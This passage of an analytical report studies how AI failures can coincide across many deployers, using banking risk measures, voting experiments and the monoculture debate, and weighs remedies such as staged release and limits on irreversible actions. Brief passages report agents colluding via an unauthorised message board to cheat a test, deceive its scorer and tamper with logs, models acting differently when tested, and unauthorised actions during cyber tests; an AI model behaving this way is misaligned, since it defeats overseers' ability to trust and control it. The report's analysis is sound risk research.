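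If 1,000 products fail on the same unusual case, the harm is the same whether the case was hard for any model or the products shared a flaw. The raw correlation between models' failures is therefore the better guide to how much harm a shared failure could do. The correlation that remains after allowing for difficulty is a better guide to how much deployers could gain by using different models, because switching models doesn't help with a case that every model fails.

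### From ordinary mistakes to misaligned acts

These studies measured ordinary mistakes, such as choosing the wrong answer to a chemistry question. A model makes such mistakes because it lacks knowledge or skill, but even a highly capable model can be misaligned. The studies also gave every model the same questions. An airline's chatbot and an insurer's claims system get different requests, so their everyday mistakes probably coincide much less often than the tests suggest.

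A low correlation would not be reassuring, because rare events hardly affect it. Suppose each of 1,000 deployers has a 5% chance of an ordinary failure on any day, independently of the others, and a hidden fault makes all of them misbehave on one day in 10,000. Although all 1,000 fail together on that day, the correlation between two deployers' failures is only 0.002, and by the effective-number formula they are equivalent to about 345 independent deployers.

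What matters here is tail dependence, the tendency of extreme events to happen together. Let each deployer's harm on a given day be X₁ or X₂, and let x₁(u) and x₂(u) be the levels that each exceeds on only a share u of days. The coefficient of tail dependence is

$$\lambda = \lim_{u\to 0} P\big(X_2 > x_2(u)\;\big|\;X_1 > x_1(u)\big)$$

*When Marginals Match but Structure Fails* (2026) shows that when one deployer has an extremely bad day, the chance that the other has one too can differ greatly, even when each risk looks exactly the same by itself. The table compares two standard ways of linking risks, both with a correlation parameter of 0.5. One uses the bell curve, as Vasicek's model does. The other uses the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, in which extreme values are more common.

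| How rare the bad day is | Chance the other deployer has one too, bell curve | Same chance, t distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13% | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 26% |
| 1 in a million | 0.5% | 25% |

As events become more extreme, the chance falls to zero with the bell curve, so λ is 0, but levels off at about 25% with the t distribution. The two would be hard to tell apart using data from ordinary days. A hidden fault that affects every deployer is worse than either, because λ is then close to 1.

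Even on ordinary questions, correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 maths questions, or 5.2%. A bell-curve calculation based on the correlation of every pair predicted about 2%. There was no gap for two models, but it grew with the number of models. Replacing the bell curve with a heavier-tailed distribution did not fit the data any better, so the paper attributes the gap to a common cause that comparing pairs cannot reveal. That cause could be a weakness that all the models share, but some of the questions may instead have been flawed, as in Bradley's examples.

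Economists measure this kind of risk in banks by looking specifically at bad periods. Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that a bank exceeds in only a small share of periods, such as 1%. The economists Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier extended it to CoVaR, the value at risk of the whole financial system when one particular bank is in distress. They then subtract the same figure for when that bank is in its normal state:

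$$\Delta\text{CoVaR}_i = \text{CoVaR}_{\text{system}\,|\,i\text{ in distress}} - \text{CoVaR}_{\text{system}\,|\,i\text{ normal}}$$

For AI, the loss could be the share of deployers whose products misbehave. Suppose this share exceeds 2% on only one in 100 of the days when a certain deployer's product works normally, but exceeds 40% on one in 100 of the days when that product misbehaves. ΔCoVaR is the difference between these two thresholds, 38 percentage points. It wouldn't show whether that deployer caused the other failures or merely had the same fault.

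SRISK, which Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle developed, reverses the condition. It estimates how much capital one bank would lack if the whole market fell sharply:

$$\text{SRISK} = kD - (1-k)\,W\,(1-\text{LRMES})$$

D is the bank's debt, W is the market value of its shares, k is the fraction of its assets that it needs as capital, and LRMES is the expected fall in its share price in the crisis. A bank with debts of 90 and shares worth 10, which needs capital of 8%, would be about 3.5 short if its shares lost 60% of their value. Deployers could be short of people to check a model's work, like the team that can review fifty doubtful cases a day but gets 5,000.

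Economists can estimate both measures for banks because share prices provide a daily record that includes several crises. No such record exists for AI failures. Kikuchi (2026), in *The Innovation Tax*, tried to study the problem in US banks, and proposed that sharing AI suppliers raises the correlation between the decisions of banks i and j:

$$\text{Corr}^{\text{AI}}_{ij,t} = \text{Corr}^{\text{baseline}}_{ij,t} + \delta\, D_{it} D_{jt}\,\text{VendorOverlap}_{ij}$$

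Corr^baseline is the correlation that two banks would have anyway, for example because interest rates affect both. Dᵢₜ is 1 if bank i has adopted generative AI by time t. VendorOverlap ranges from 0 for banks with no AI suppliers in common to 1 for banks with exactly the same suppliers, and δ is how much complete overlap adds to the correlation.

Kikuchi never estimated δ, because the data didn't include the banks' suppliers. Kikuchi instead linked banks of similar size, counted a bank as using AI if its official filings contained certain keywords, and found that banks were more profitable when similar banks had adopted AI. This doesn't establish Kikuchi's conclusion that large banks are becoming "algorithmically coupled", because the profits of similar banks can rise together for many reasons, and Kikuchi didn't measure whether their AI systems make the same mistakes. The formula is still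 a sensible starting point for anyone who can find out which models banks use and what those models decide.

A recent incident shows that misaligned acts can be strongly correlated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems over several days in July 2026. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate, closed-off environments used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a method of cheating on a cybersecurity test, and they then tried to deceive the system that scored them, including by tampering with logs. Tieman and Markou note that agents rarely refused to take part. But the agents could read one another's messages, so the incident mixes a common cause with direct contagion and doesn't show how many would have cheated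 by themselves. The agents also all came from one company.

Researchers could put many models, and several fine-tuned versions of each, through the same situations that offer a chance to deceive, sabotage or exceed permissions, keeping the agents apart and scoring how serious each act was. They could then calculate how often one model misbehaves seriously when another does, and see whether that rate falls towards zero or levels off for rarer and more serious acts. For insurers that share a model, *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) suggests measuring the dependence between their errors again after each insurer has fine-tuned the model on its own claims. Comparing misbehaviour before and after fine-tuning in the same way would show how much of a shared tendency to misbehave survives.

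The experiment would have to be large. If a model misbehaves seriously in one situation out of 10,000, a million situations would produce about 100 cases. If a second model misbehaved in half of those, researchers could estimate the overlap to within about 10 percentage points. They could test fewer situations by choosing ones likely to cause trouble, but the result would then depend on which ones they chose. If they left out the trigger for a fault, the models would look safer and more independent than they are.

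## Does using different models limit the damage?

Dividing deployers among several models raises the chance that some will be affected by a fault, but greatly lowers the chance that all will be. Suppose one model serves every deployer and has a 1% chance each year of a fault that affects them all. If four independent models each serve a quarter of deployers instead, and each has a 1% chance each year of a fault that affects all its deployers, the chance that at least one fails in a given year is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. The chance that all four fail in the same year is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. In both cases, an average of 1% of deployers have a faulty model each year.

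The one-in-100-million figure depends almost entirely on the models being independent. The last two rows of the table assume that part of each model's 1% comes from a fault all four share, such as a gap in their training text.

| | At least a quarter of deployers affected | At least half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Four independent models | 3.9% | 0.06% | 0.000001% |
| Four models, a tenth of the risk shared | 3.7% | 0.15% | 0.1% |
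| Four models, half of the risk shared | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

If four models each have a 1% chance of a serious fault and share a tenth of that risk, the correlation between any two models' faults is only about 0.1, but all four are 100,000 times as likely to fail together as four independent models. In Begin and colleagues' tests, ordinary mistakes had a correlation of 0.40 across model families. If serious faults were equally correlated, using four models would reduce the chance of total failure from 1% to about 0.4%, which is useful but far from the one in 100 million that independent models would give. Using different models also doesn't stop agents from following one another under stress, as in Nagaraj and Lee's theorem.

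Whether using different models helps depends on how harm grows with the number of deployers affected. If twice as many failures do twice the harm, four models do as much harm on average as one. But harm often grows faster than that, because when only some deployers fail, customers can go elsewhere and there are enough specialists to make repairs. Suppose harm grows with the square of the share affected, so that a fault at every deployer is 16 times as bad as a fault at a quarter of them. Four models that fail independently would then reduce expected harm by about three quarters compared with one.

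Using different models increases the risk if a single failure is enough for a disaster. For example, if the worry is that some model will help a terrorist build a biological weapon, four independent models are almost four times as dangerous as one. The case for diversity therefore applies to failures that are dangerous because many happen at once, such as errors in every bank's fraud checks on the same day.

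### Two models in one product

A single deployer can also use several models, and the effect depends on how it connects them. Suppose there are two deployers and two models, and each model independently fails 10% of the time.

| Arrangement | A given deployer fails | Both fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both deployers use the same model | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Each deployer uses a different model | 10% | 1% | 19% |
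| Both deployers use both models in a chain | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Both deployers use one model and keep the other as a backup | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In a chain, the product needs both models to work. If an insurer uses one model to read documents and another to decide claims, a mistake by either can produce a wrong decision. The bottom two rows would look the same on a list of suppliers, but a chain nearly doubles each deployer's risk, while a backup cuts it by nine tenths. The Cambridge survey found that financial firms use about two large providers on average, but this doesn't show whether using two makes them safer.

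The backup row also assumes that the deployer always notices when its main model fails, which is reasonable for an outage but not for misbehaviour. If the deployer notices only half of the failures, its risk is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 5.5%, and it loses half of the backup's benefit.

Running two models on every case and comparing their answers can reveal a problem, but not which model is right. With three models, the deployer can take a majority vote. If each is independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time. Voting works well for approving or refusing a loan, but it is harder to apply to an agent that writes emails and edits files, because two good agents may do the same job differently.

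Many companies have an employee check the model's output, but the check is not independent if the employee approves whatever the model suggests. Hatmi (2026), in *The Flattening*, argues that employees defer to AI even when it is wrong, so their mistakes start to coincide with the AI's. According to Hatmi, an organisation's decisions can then improve on average while its exposure to rare, extreme losses grows.

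### When everyone diversifies in the same way

Holding a mixture of assets usually makes a bank safer, but *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) showed that it can make the whole banking system less safe, because banks with the same mixture tend to fail together.

Suppose, for example, that there are two kinds of loan. Each year, each kind has a 90% chance of losing nothing, a 9% chance of losing 30% of its value and a 1% chance of losing everything. Losses on the two kinds are independent. A bank fails if it loses more than 20% of its portfolio. If two banks each hold a different kind, each bank has a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and there is a 1% chance that both fail.

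Now suppose both banks divide their money equally between the two kinds. A 30% fall in one kind costs each bank only 15%, which it can survive. The banks fail only if both kinds lose value or either becomes worthless, which happens in 2.8% of years. Each bank is much safer than before, but they always fail together, so the chance of a joint failure rises from 1% to 2.8%.

Suppose one bank's failure costs 1 unit, and a joint failure costs an extra E because nobody is left to take over the banks' customers. The expected cost is 0.2 + 0.01E when the banks hold different loans and 0.056 + 0.028E when they hold the same mixture. Diversifying is therefore worse if E is more than 8. Wagner found that when joint failures have extra costs, full diversification is no longer best, and the best amount may be very small. The argument also applies to banks that insure one another.

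Majority voting has the same effect on AI deployers. Suppose three deployers each use a different model, and each model is independently wrong 10% of the time. On a case that all three deployers face, they are all wrong 0.1% of the time. If each deployer instead takes a majority vote of the same three models, each is wrong only 2.8% of the time, but they are always wrong together, so all three fail 28 times as often.

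In 2011 Nicholas Beale and colleagues called this conflict the regulator's dilemma. A regulator who pushes each bank to be as safe as possible may push them all towards the same mixture. In the team's models, the expected cost of joint failures depended mostly on how much risk banks took on and how different their holdings were. The team suggested rewarding banks for diversifying in different ways. If the example had four kinds of loan, each bank could hold a different two. Each would still have a 2.8% chance of failing, but both would fail in only 0.08% of years.

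The same approach would work for AI if deployers built their panels from different models. But two separate panels of three need six models that are good enough and reasonably independent, and the market may not have that many. In the SynthAVE study of AI judges, 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges.

### Voting among programs

Software engineers were using voting long before foundation models. In N-version programming, several teams independently write the same program, and a computer runs every version and takes the majority answer. If failures are rare and independent, the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially as the number of versions grows.

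In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program, without communicating, that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. In a million random test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A small number of mistakes, many of them in geometry, explained most of the joint failures.

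In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 set-ups, and gave each the original specification. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed a first test of 200 cases and were then tested on a million more, where 27 of them never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

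The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. But if the points form a long, thin triangle, a smaller circle can contain them, with only two of the points on its edge. Programs in every language made this mistake, and using a different agent system did little to prevent it. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same agent system and 55% of pairs from different systems.

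Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the groups averaged 131 failures, compared with 387 for a single program. About 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

The fall in the average makes voting look more protective against shared mistakes than it was. One very poor program, which two others could easily outvote, failed 10,469 times, or 56% of all the failures by single programs. The published counts suggest that 18 of the 48 programs shared a fault that affected the same 419 inputs. A random group of three has a 31% chance of including at least two of those programs, so groups would fail on an average of 131 of these inputs, which accounts for their entire average. Single programs failed on an average of 157 of them, so voting reduced the shared failures by only about a sixth, while removing almost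 all the others.

Using five programs instead of three would have lowered the chance that a majority had the shared fault only slightly, from 31% to 27%. A vote among all 48 would have eliminated that chance, because only 18 had the fault. If more than half had shared it, a vote among all 48 would have failed on all 419 inputs.

The experiment used a single specification, and a reference program could check the answers exactly. AI products face many situations with no agreed right answer. But the pattern is probably general, because voting works well against a fault only when few of the voters have it.

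### Can developers train models to fail separately?

If independent models are scarce, a developer might try to make some by training the same design several times. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines when this can work for classifiers, which sort cases into two groups, such as people who should and should not get a loan. The paper examines whether someone with only one set of training data can produce several accurate classifiers that rarely all misjudge the same person.

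Whether different models limit the damage depends on where the mistakes come from. Some result from random choices during training, so training again with new random choices may produce a classifier that correctly handles a case the first one got wrong. Cohen and colleagues proved that this works well for "replicable" methods, which usually produce the same classifier from different samples of data if the random choices are the same. With these methods, the chance that every classifier is wrong about a person falls exponentially as the developer trains more of them, provided that a single classifier would probably be right about that person.

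Other mistakes come from the data. If the data include nobody from a small group of creditworthy people, every classifier may reject that group, however many times the developer repeats the training. For a group that makes up a share p of the population, the chance that n random examples contain none of its members is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If the group makes up one in 1,000 people, a sample of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 examples, and to one in a million about 13,800. Cohen and colleagues proved that in the worst case no learning method can avoid this need for extra data.

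These theorems don't cover foundation models, but the distinction probably applies to them too. Developers that train on much of the same text may have the same gaps in their data, so starting from different weights would not make their models independent in situations the text never described. This is a particular problem for faults with rare triggers. For example, two companies' models could both misbehave in a kind of crisis that was missing from their training data.

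### Three outages on one morning

A backup supplier can be unavailable at the same time as the main one, as customers found on 3 September 2026. Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, began reporting problems within minutes of each other, soon after 9:25 a.m. in New York. OpenAI reported errors in ChatGPT and Codex from 10:43. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) compared the companies' incident records and found that all three services had problems at once for 93 minutes. The real overlap may have been shorter, because a company can leave an incident open after its service has recovered. Some people also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google had not confirmed a widespread outage.

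The companies gave different explanations. SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners" as well as to Grok's users. Anthropic mentioned infrastructure problems, and OpenAI mentioned a "routing error". ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had announced no downtime at their cloud services that day. The network company Cloudflare said its services were working normally.

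The one documented link between two of the affected companies is that Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre that is also in Memphis. The timing fits a shared cause for the Claude and Grok outages. If each service had one outage a week at a random time, a given Claude outage would start within five minutes of a Grok outage about one time in 1,000. The true chance is higher because outages are more common at busy hours, but coincidence still seems less likely than a shared cause. However, none of the companies has connected the outages, and nobody has established a common cause.

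OpenAI's outage began more than an hour later. Some people on social media guessed that Claude and Grok users had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it, according to ITPro, but there is no direct evidence of this. Overload is still a real weakness of backup plans, because a backup that works for one customer may not work when everyone needs it. If three services of equal size each normally run at 70% of capacity and two fail, demand on the third could reach 210% of its capacity.

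All of this concerns outages. A power failure in Memphis would not make Claude and Grok give the same bad advice, but the episode shows how hard it is for customers to judge whether their suppliers are independent. Financial ties make it harder. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) examined deals from 2021 to 2025 in which one AI firm invested in another. By value, 46.4% were between companies that also had a supply relationship.

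Shared weaknesses in behaviour, which the Zurich and St. Gallen researchers call correlation risk, are harder to see than a shared data centre. Cueto (2026) explains in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* that the pattern might appear only in complaints, insurance claims or lawsuits across many organisations. Each organisation might treat its own complaints as an isolated problem.

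The Zurich and St. Gallen report, published in November 2026, sorts AI risks into four zones, according to how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread:

1. Limited losses that people understand and existing insurance can in principle cover.
2. Risks with identifiable causes that can affect many companies at once.
3. Errors that are hard to understand, with unclear responsibility for them.
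4. Systemic risks whose causes and scale hardly anyone could determine in advance.

An outage at a shared data centre belongs in zone 2. A company that learns of the connection can choose a supplier that uses a different site. An undiscovered tendency to misbehave that several developers' models share belongs in zone 4. Buying from more suppliers is much less likely to help in that case, because nobody knows which suppliers' models lack the fault.

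### The dispute over monoculture

Even if a shared model is more accurate than the alternatives, everyone might be better off not sharing it. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved this for a simple model of hiring. Two firms hire one person each, and a random draw decides which firm chooses first. Each can rank the applicants with its own algorithm or with a more accurate shared one. In some cases, each firm prefers the shared algorithm whatever the other does, yet they hire worse people on average than if both had used their own.

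For example, suppose there are three applicants, one excellent and two ordinary. A firm's own algorithm ranks the excellent applicant first 60% of the time, and the shared algorithm does so 70% of the time. When either algorithm gets this wrong, it is equally likely to rank the excellent applicant second or third. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the excellent applicant.

| | Other firm uses its own algorithm | Other firm uses the shared algorithm |
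|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own algorithm | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the shared algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

The shared algorithm gives the firm a better chance in both columns, so both firms adopt it and each ends up with a 42.5% chance. If both had kept their own algorithms, each would have had a 44% chance. When the first firm passes over the excellent applicant, a second firm using its own algorithm has a fresh chance to notice the mistake, while one using the shared algorithm relies on the same ranking that caused it.

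Raghavan has since argued that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) first argue that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how firms choose, in reply to the most common objection, that people rejected by a shared algorithm will be shut out everywhere. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people remain without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A shared algorithm may change who those ten are, but that doesn't mean the same social group is more likely to lose out.

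Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms bring more information to the market, but a single algorithm could combine it all. In their simulations with 1,000 applicants, firms that shared an average of many independent estimates hired the best people. Firms that each used a separate estimate came close behind, and firms that shared a single estimate did somewhat worse. They admit that combining the estimates may be impractical, since somebody has to pay to collect them.

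Their argument also relies on competition. If every firm uses the same algorithm, a firm that finds a new source of information can hire good people the others have overlooked. Building on earlier work, they argue that when firms are free to choose, the total value of their hires is at least half the best possible total, and usually much closer to that maximum.

The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most persuasive concerns experimentation. An excellent option may do badly in its first few trials, and people who all see the same results may then give up on it. If several groups keep separate records, one of them is more likely to keep trying it. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, a shared system is more likely than separate ones to misjudge which option is best. They add that real platforms often experiment deliberately, which reduces the problem.

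### Which arguments apply to rare, severe failures?

The reply about exclusion does not apply to harmful failures. It works because someone gets each job, so one applicant's loss is another's gain. Harmful failures have no fixed total. If a model wrongly cancels policies at one insurer, customers at another insurer using the same model are no safer. Hedden and Raghavan recognise that results can differ where there is no fixed total, as with film awards, which could all go to the same actor. Medicine and criminal justice are closer to the cases that matter here, but they leave those to future work.

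Competition is also a weaker safeguard against rare failures. A firm that hires differently from its rivals can benefit every year, but a deployer that avoids the most popular model may see no benefit for decades, until that model fails. Much of the benefit then goes to other people, such as patients who can still use a hospital whose systems work. The deployer would gain some customers from its rivals, but until then it would have to use a model it liked less. Kleinberg and Raghavan's dilemma therefore seems to apply to AI deployers more readily than the reply to it does.

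The limit of one half isn't reassuring either, because it applies to the average quality of hires, and a system can do well on average while still having a small chance of failing completely. Combining many models into one improves ordinary decisions, but if every deployer used the same combination, they would have the problem Wagner found in banks.

Hedden and Raghavan's best point in favour of monoculture may be that a shared algorithm is easier to inspect, because an investigator can trace bad outcomes directly to it instead of having to work out how many algorithms interact. This applies to AI safety too, since researchers could concentrate on one model and a single repair could protect every deployer that used a hosted copy. But researchers would still need other models for comparison. Jo and colleagues found almost no correlation among OpenAI's models until they added models from other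 companies to the analysis.

The argument about experimentation also applies here, in a slightly different form. If deployers use several models, people can see how each behaves in practice and learn which are safer, which they couldn't do if everyone used the same one.

### The cost of leaving the safest model

The opening example assumed that all four models were equally safe. In practice, a deployer that leaves the most popular model may have to accept a less safe one. Suppose the safest model has a 1% chance each year of a serious fault, the next safest has a 3% chance, and their faults are independent. The last column of the table shows the expected harm if harm grows with the square of the share of deployers affected, scaled so that it equals 1 when everyone uses the safest model.

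| Share of deployers on the less safe model | Average share affected | Chance that all are affected | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| A quarter | 1.5% | 0.03% | 0.76 |
| Half | 2% | 0.03% | 1.02 |
| All | 3% | 3% | 3 |

Moving a quarter of deployers off the safest model reduces expected harm by 24%, even though it triples those deployers' own risk. Moving half of all deployers gives no overall benefit. If harm grew in proportion to the number of deployers affected, any move away from the safest model would increase expected harm.

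Shared faults make it less worthwhile to move some deployers from the safest model to another. If half of the safest model's 1% risk came from a fault that the other model also had, moving a quarter of deployers would reduce expected harm by only about 6%. The deployers that moved would still face three times as much risk as before.

They would therefore be taking on a burden to make other people safer, and few companies would volunteer. A regulator's instruction to use a less safe model would also be hard to defend to a customer harmed by that model. The case for using different models is easier to make for tasks where people check the output, because a fault there does less damage.

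All of this assumes that somebody knows which model is safest. Serious faults are rare, so a few years without one are weak evidence of whether a model's annual risk is 1% or 3%. Tests before release can also miss problems, as OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy. If one model has a 1% risk and another has a 3% risk, but nobody can tell which is which, the expected risk of choosing either is 2%. Dividing deployers between the two models then leaves each deployer's expected risk unchanged and makes it much less likely that they will all fail at once.

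## What would make a shared failure smaller?

The harm from a shared fault depends on how likely the fault is, how many deployers it reaches, how much harm it does at each of them, and how long it lasts. The expected harm in a year is

$$p \times gN \times h \times t$$

where p is the chance that the fault occurs that year, N the number of deployers, g the share of them exposed, h the daily harm at each exposed deployer, and t the number of days until somebody stops it.

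Suppose the fault has a 1% chance of occurring in a given year (p), all of 1,000 deployers are exposed, and it does 2 units of harm a day at each for 50 days. A year in which the fault occurs then brings 100,000 units of harm, and the expected harm is 1,000 units a year. Halving any of the terms halves the expected harm, but halving p only makes the bad year rarer. Reducing the harm in that year to 50,000 units requires halving the number of deployers exposed (g), the daily harm at each (h) or the number of days the fault lasts (t).

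| Remedy | Term it mainly changes | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the base model before release | Chance of the fault | Developer |
| Staged release and pinned versions | Share exposed | Developer and deployers |
| Limits on irreversible actions | Harm at each deployer | Deployers |
| Tested fallbacks | Time until the harm stops | Deployers |
| Limits or surcharges on concentration | Share exposed, or chance of the fault | Regulators |
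| System-wide stress tests | None directly | Regulators |

### Testing the base model

Testing a base model well protects everyone who uses it. If tests catch 80% of serious faults, the probability p that one reaches users falls from 1% to 0.2%, though a fault that gets through does as much harm as before.

Deployers can't easily check a model for weaknesses themselves. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that users may never hear of weaknesses the developer knows about, often because of commercial secrecy, and that the developer doesn't know how people will use the model. Rodríguez Fernández proposes requiring independent national institutes to try to break any frontier model before its developer offers it to systemically important banks.

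Testing delays useful products, and a model may pass because it detects that it is being tested, a problem that Nagaraj and Lee note has no equivalent in banking. If every developer relied on the same institute's tests, those tests could also miss the same kinds of fault in all of their models. Tests can also do harm. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) mentions cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute in which models took unauthorised action against other organisations' systems.

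### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can release a new model to 1% of deployers first and to the rest later. How much this helps depends on how quickly the developer can undo a fault once someone reports it.

Suppose each exposed deployer has a 0.5% chance per day of discovering the fault. The fault then causes an average of 1/0.005 = 200 deployer-days of harm before the first report, whether 1,000 deployers use the model for about five hours or ten use it for 20 days. If the developer could fix the fault instantly, staging the release would not reduce this harm. But if the repair takes five days, a full release adds 5,000 deployer-days of harm, while a release to ten deployers adds 50. Staging therefore cuts the total from 5,200 deployer-days to 250, or by about 95%.

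This assumes that the first stage lasts until somebody finds the fault. Ten deployers would have a 39% chance of finding it within ten days and a 95% chance within 60. Two months is a long time to hold back a model, especially one that fixes a security hole. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, said that security fixes were important but could add to problems if rushed, according to MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models* (2026). Staging also does little against a fault whose trigger doesn't occur during the trial.

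Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows another drawback. Rodríguez Fernández reports that about 40 organisations had access by May. Anthropic limited access because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, not because of any sign of misalignment. Every major bank faced the same potential attackers, but few could use the model to find their own weaknesses first.

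Pinning also spreads out adoption, because deployers switch to a new version at different times. But developers eventually retire old versions, and Trout and colleagues warn that withdrawing a widely used model could change many businesses' risks at once. If most deployers wait until the last day, they will still switch together, only later. Staggered retirement dates would avoid that, but developers would have to run old models for longer.

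### Limits on irreversible actions

An agent without permission to delete a company's database is much less likely to destroy it, however badly the model behaves. A company can withhold such permissions, or send large payments through a separate process that no agent controls. Nagaraj and Lee prove that when harm can't be undone, deployers can lower the worst case only by preventing the action or reducing the share of agents exposed to the fault.

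In their model, a disastrous action does harm θ. Each agent has a chance φ₀ of taking one in an ordinary period. When the shared fault occurs, which has probability p, that chance rises to φ for the share g of agents that are exposed. Prevention of strength c removes a fraction c of the increase. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall of the average harm approaches

$$\theta\varphi_0 + \theta\, g\,(\varphi-\varphi_0)(1-c)\,\frac{p}{1-\tau}$$

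The reasoning is the same as for their theorem on shared faults, again with p no larger than 1 − τ, except that harm now depends on the share of agents that take a disastrous action. That share is close to φ₀ in an ordinary period and φ₀ + g(φ − φ₀)(1 − c) when the fault occurs.

The first row of the table uses Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative values: θ = 1, φ₀ = 1%, φ = 50%, p = 3%, τ = 95%, and every agent exposed. Each other row makes one change.

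| Change | Worst-5% average harm |
|---|---|
| None | 0.304 |
| Ten times as many agents | 0.304 |
| Faster review after the action | 0.304 |
| Half as many agents exposed | 0.157 |
| Fault half as likely | 0.157 |
| Prevention removes 90% of the increase | 0.039 |
| Review stops 90% of the actions beforehand | 0.030 |
| Review stops 90% in ordinary periods but 20% during the fault | 0.240 |

Nagaraj and Lee take the fault's probability, p, as given, but a developer can reduce p by testing its model well. The row for a less likely fault shows that this also lowers the worst-5% average, which qualifies the theorem's conclusion.

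A more important limitation is the assumption that review acts after the deed. Once that is granted, it follows almost immediately that review can't help, because the harm is already done. Nagaraj and Lee accept that the result weakens if review can stop a fraction q of disastrous actions beforehand. For a single agent, if disasters of at least size θ occur with probability p, the worst-case average is at least θp/(1 − τ). Review beforehand lowers that limit to

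$$(1-q)\,\frac{\theta\,p}{1-\tau}$$

The same algebra applies to many agents, because each agent's chance of completing a disastrous action is multiplied by 1 − q. If q is 90%, the average over the worst 5% of cases falls from 0.304 to 0.030, which is about as good as prevention.

But q has to stay high during the fault. In the last row of the table, reviewers who normally stop 90% of disastrous actions stop only 20% when thousands of cases arrive at once, and most of the benefit disappears. A deployer can guard against this by making each dangerous action wait for approval. Excess cases then wait in a queue instead of going ahead unreviewed, as long as the reviewers don't start approving everything to clear it. Nagaraj and Lee count compulsory human sign-off in a hospital as prevention, because the agent can't complete the decision alone. Their theorem is therefore a reason not to rely on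 review afterwards, but it doesn't count against human review in general.

Prevention can make agents less useful, since part of their value is that they act without waiting for anyone. In Nagaraj and Lee's invented example, a unit of prevention costs four times as much as a unit of review, yet the cheapest acceptable combination still blocks 99% of disastrous actions. Irreversible actions are also hard to list in full in advance, and some are impractical to prohibit. Few companies would forbid an agent to send any email, for example, even though emails can't be unsent. Limits on size can help in such cases. If 1,000 deployers each cap their agents' payments at $10,000 a day, a shared fault can misdirect at most $10 million a day.

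When agents can persuade one another to act, a fault may expose more agents than had it at first, so Nagaraj and Lee add limits on which agents may message which others.

### Fallbacks that somebody has tested

A deployer with a fallback can switch to older software, another model or its own staff while the developer repairs the fault. In the example of a 50-day fault, if people notice it on day 40, switching at once avoids the last ten days, or a fifth of the harm.

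Trout and colleagues report that most application developers keep a backup with another model provider. But they say these backups are currently designed mainly to manage load at single organisations. Such a system might switch providers when a model stops answering but not when it gives bad answers.

A fallback can also fail when it is needed. Instructions written for one model may work badly with another, and employees may be out of practice at a job that AI has done for two years. A deployer could find such problems early by running on its fallback for a day every few months. Service would be slower on those days, and the deployer would have to pay for capacity that is idle most of the time. If the fallback can handle only a fifth of the normal work, the deployer also has to decide in advance which customers to serve first.

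### Limits and surcharges on concentration

Regulators make the world's largest banks hold extra capital, usually between 1% and 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets, because their failure would do more damage. The US Federal Reserve based its version on the idea that a large bank's expected damage to the system should be no greater than that of a smaller reference bank:

$$p_{\text{large}} \times H_{\text{large}} = p_{\text{ref}} \times H_{\text{ref}}$$

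Here p is the chance that the bank fails and H is the damage if it does. For AI models, suppose harm grows with the square of the share of deployers affected. A serious fault in a model that serves 40% of deployers would then do 16 times as much harm as one in a model that serves 10%. If the model with the 10% share has a 1% chance of a serious fault each year, the other would need a chance of about 0.06% to keep expected harm the same.

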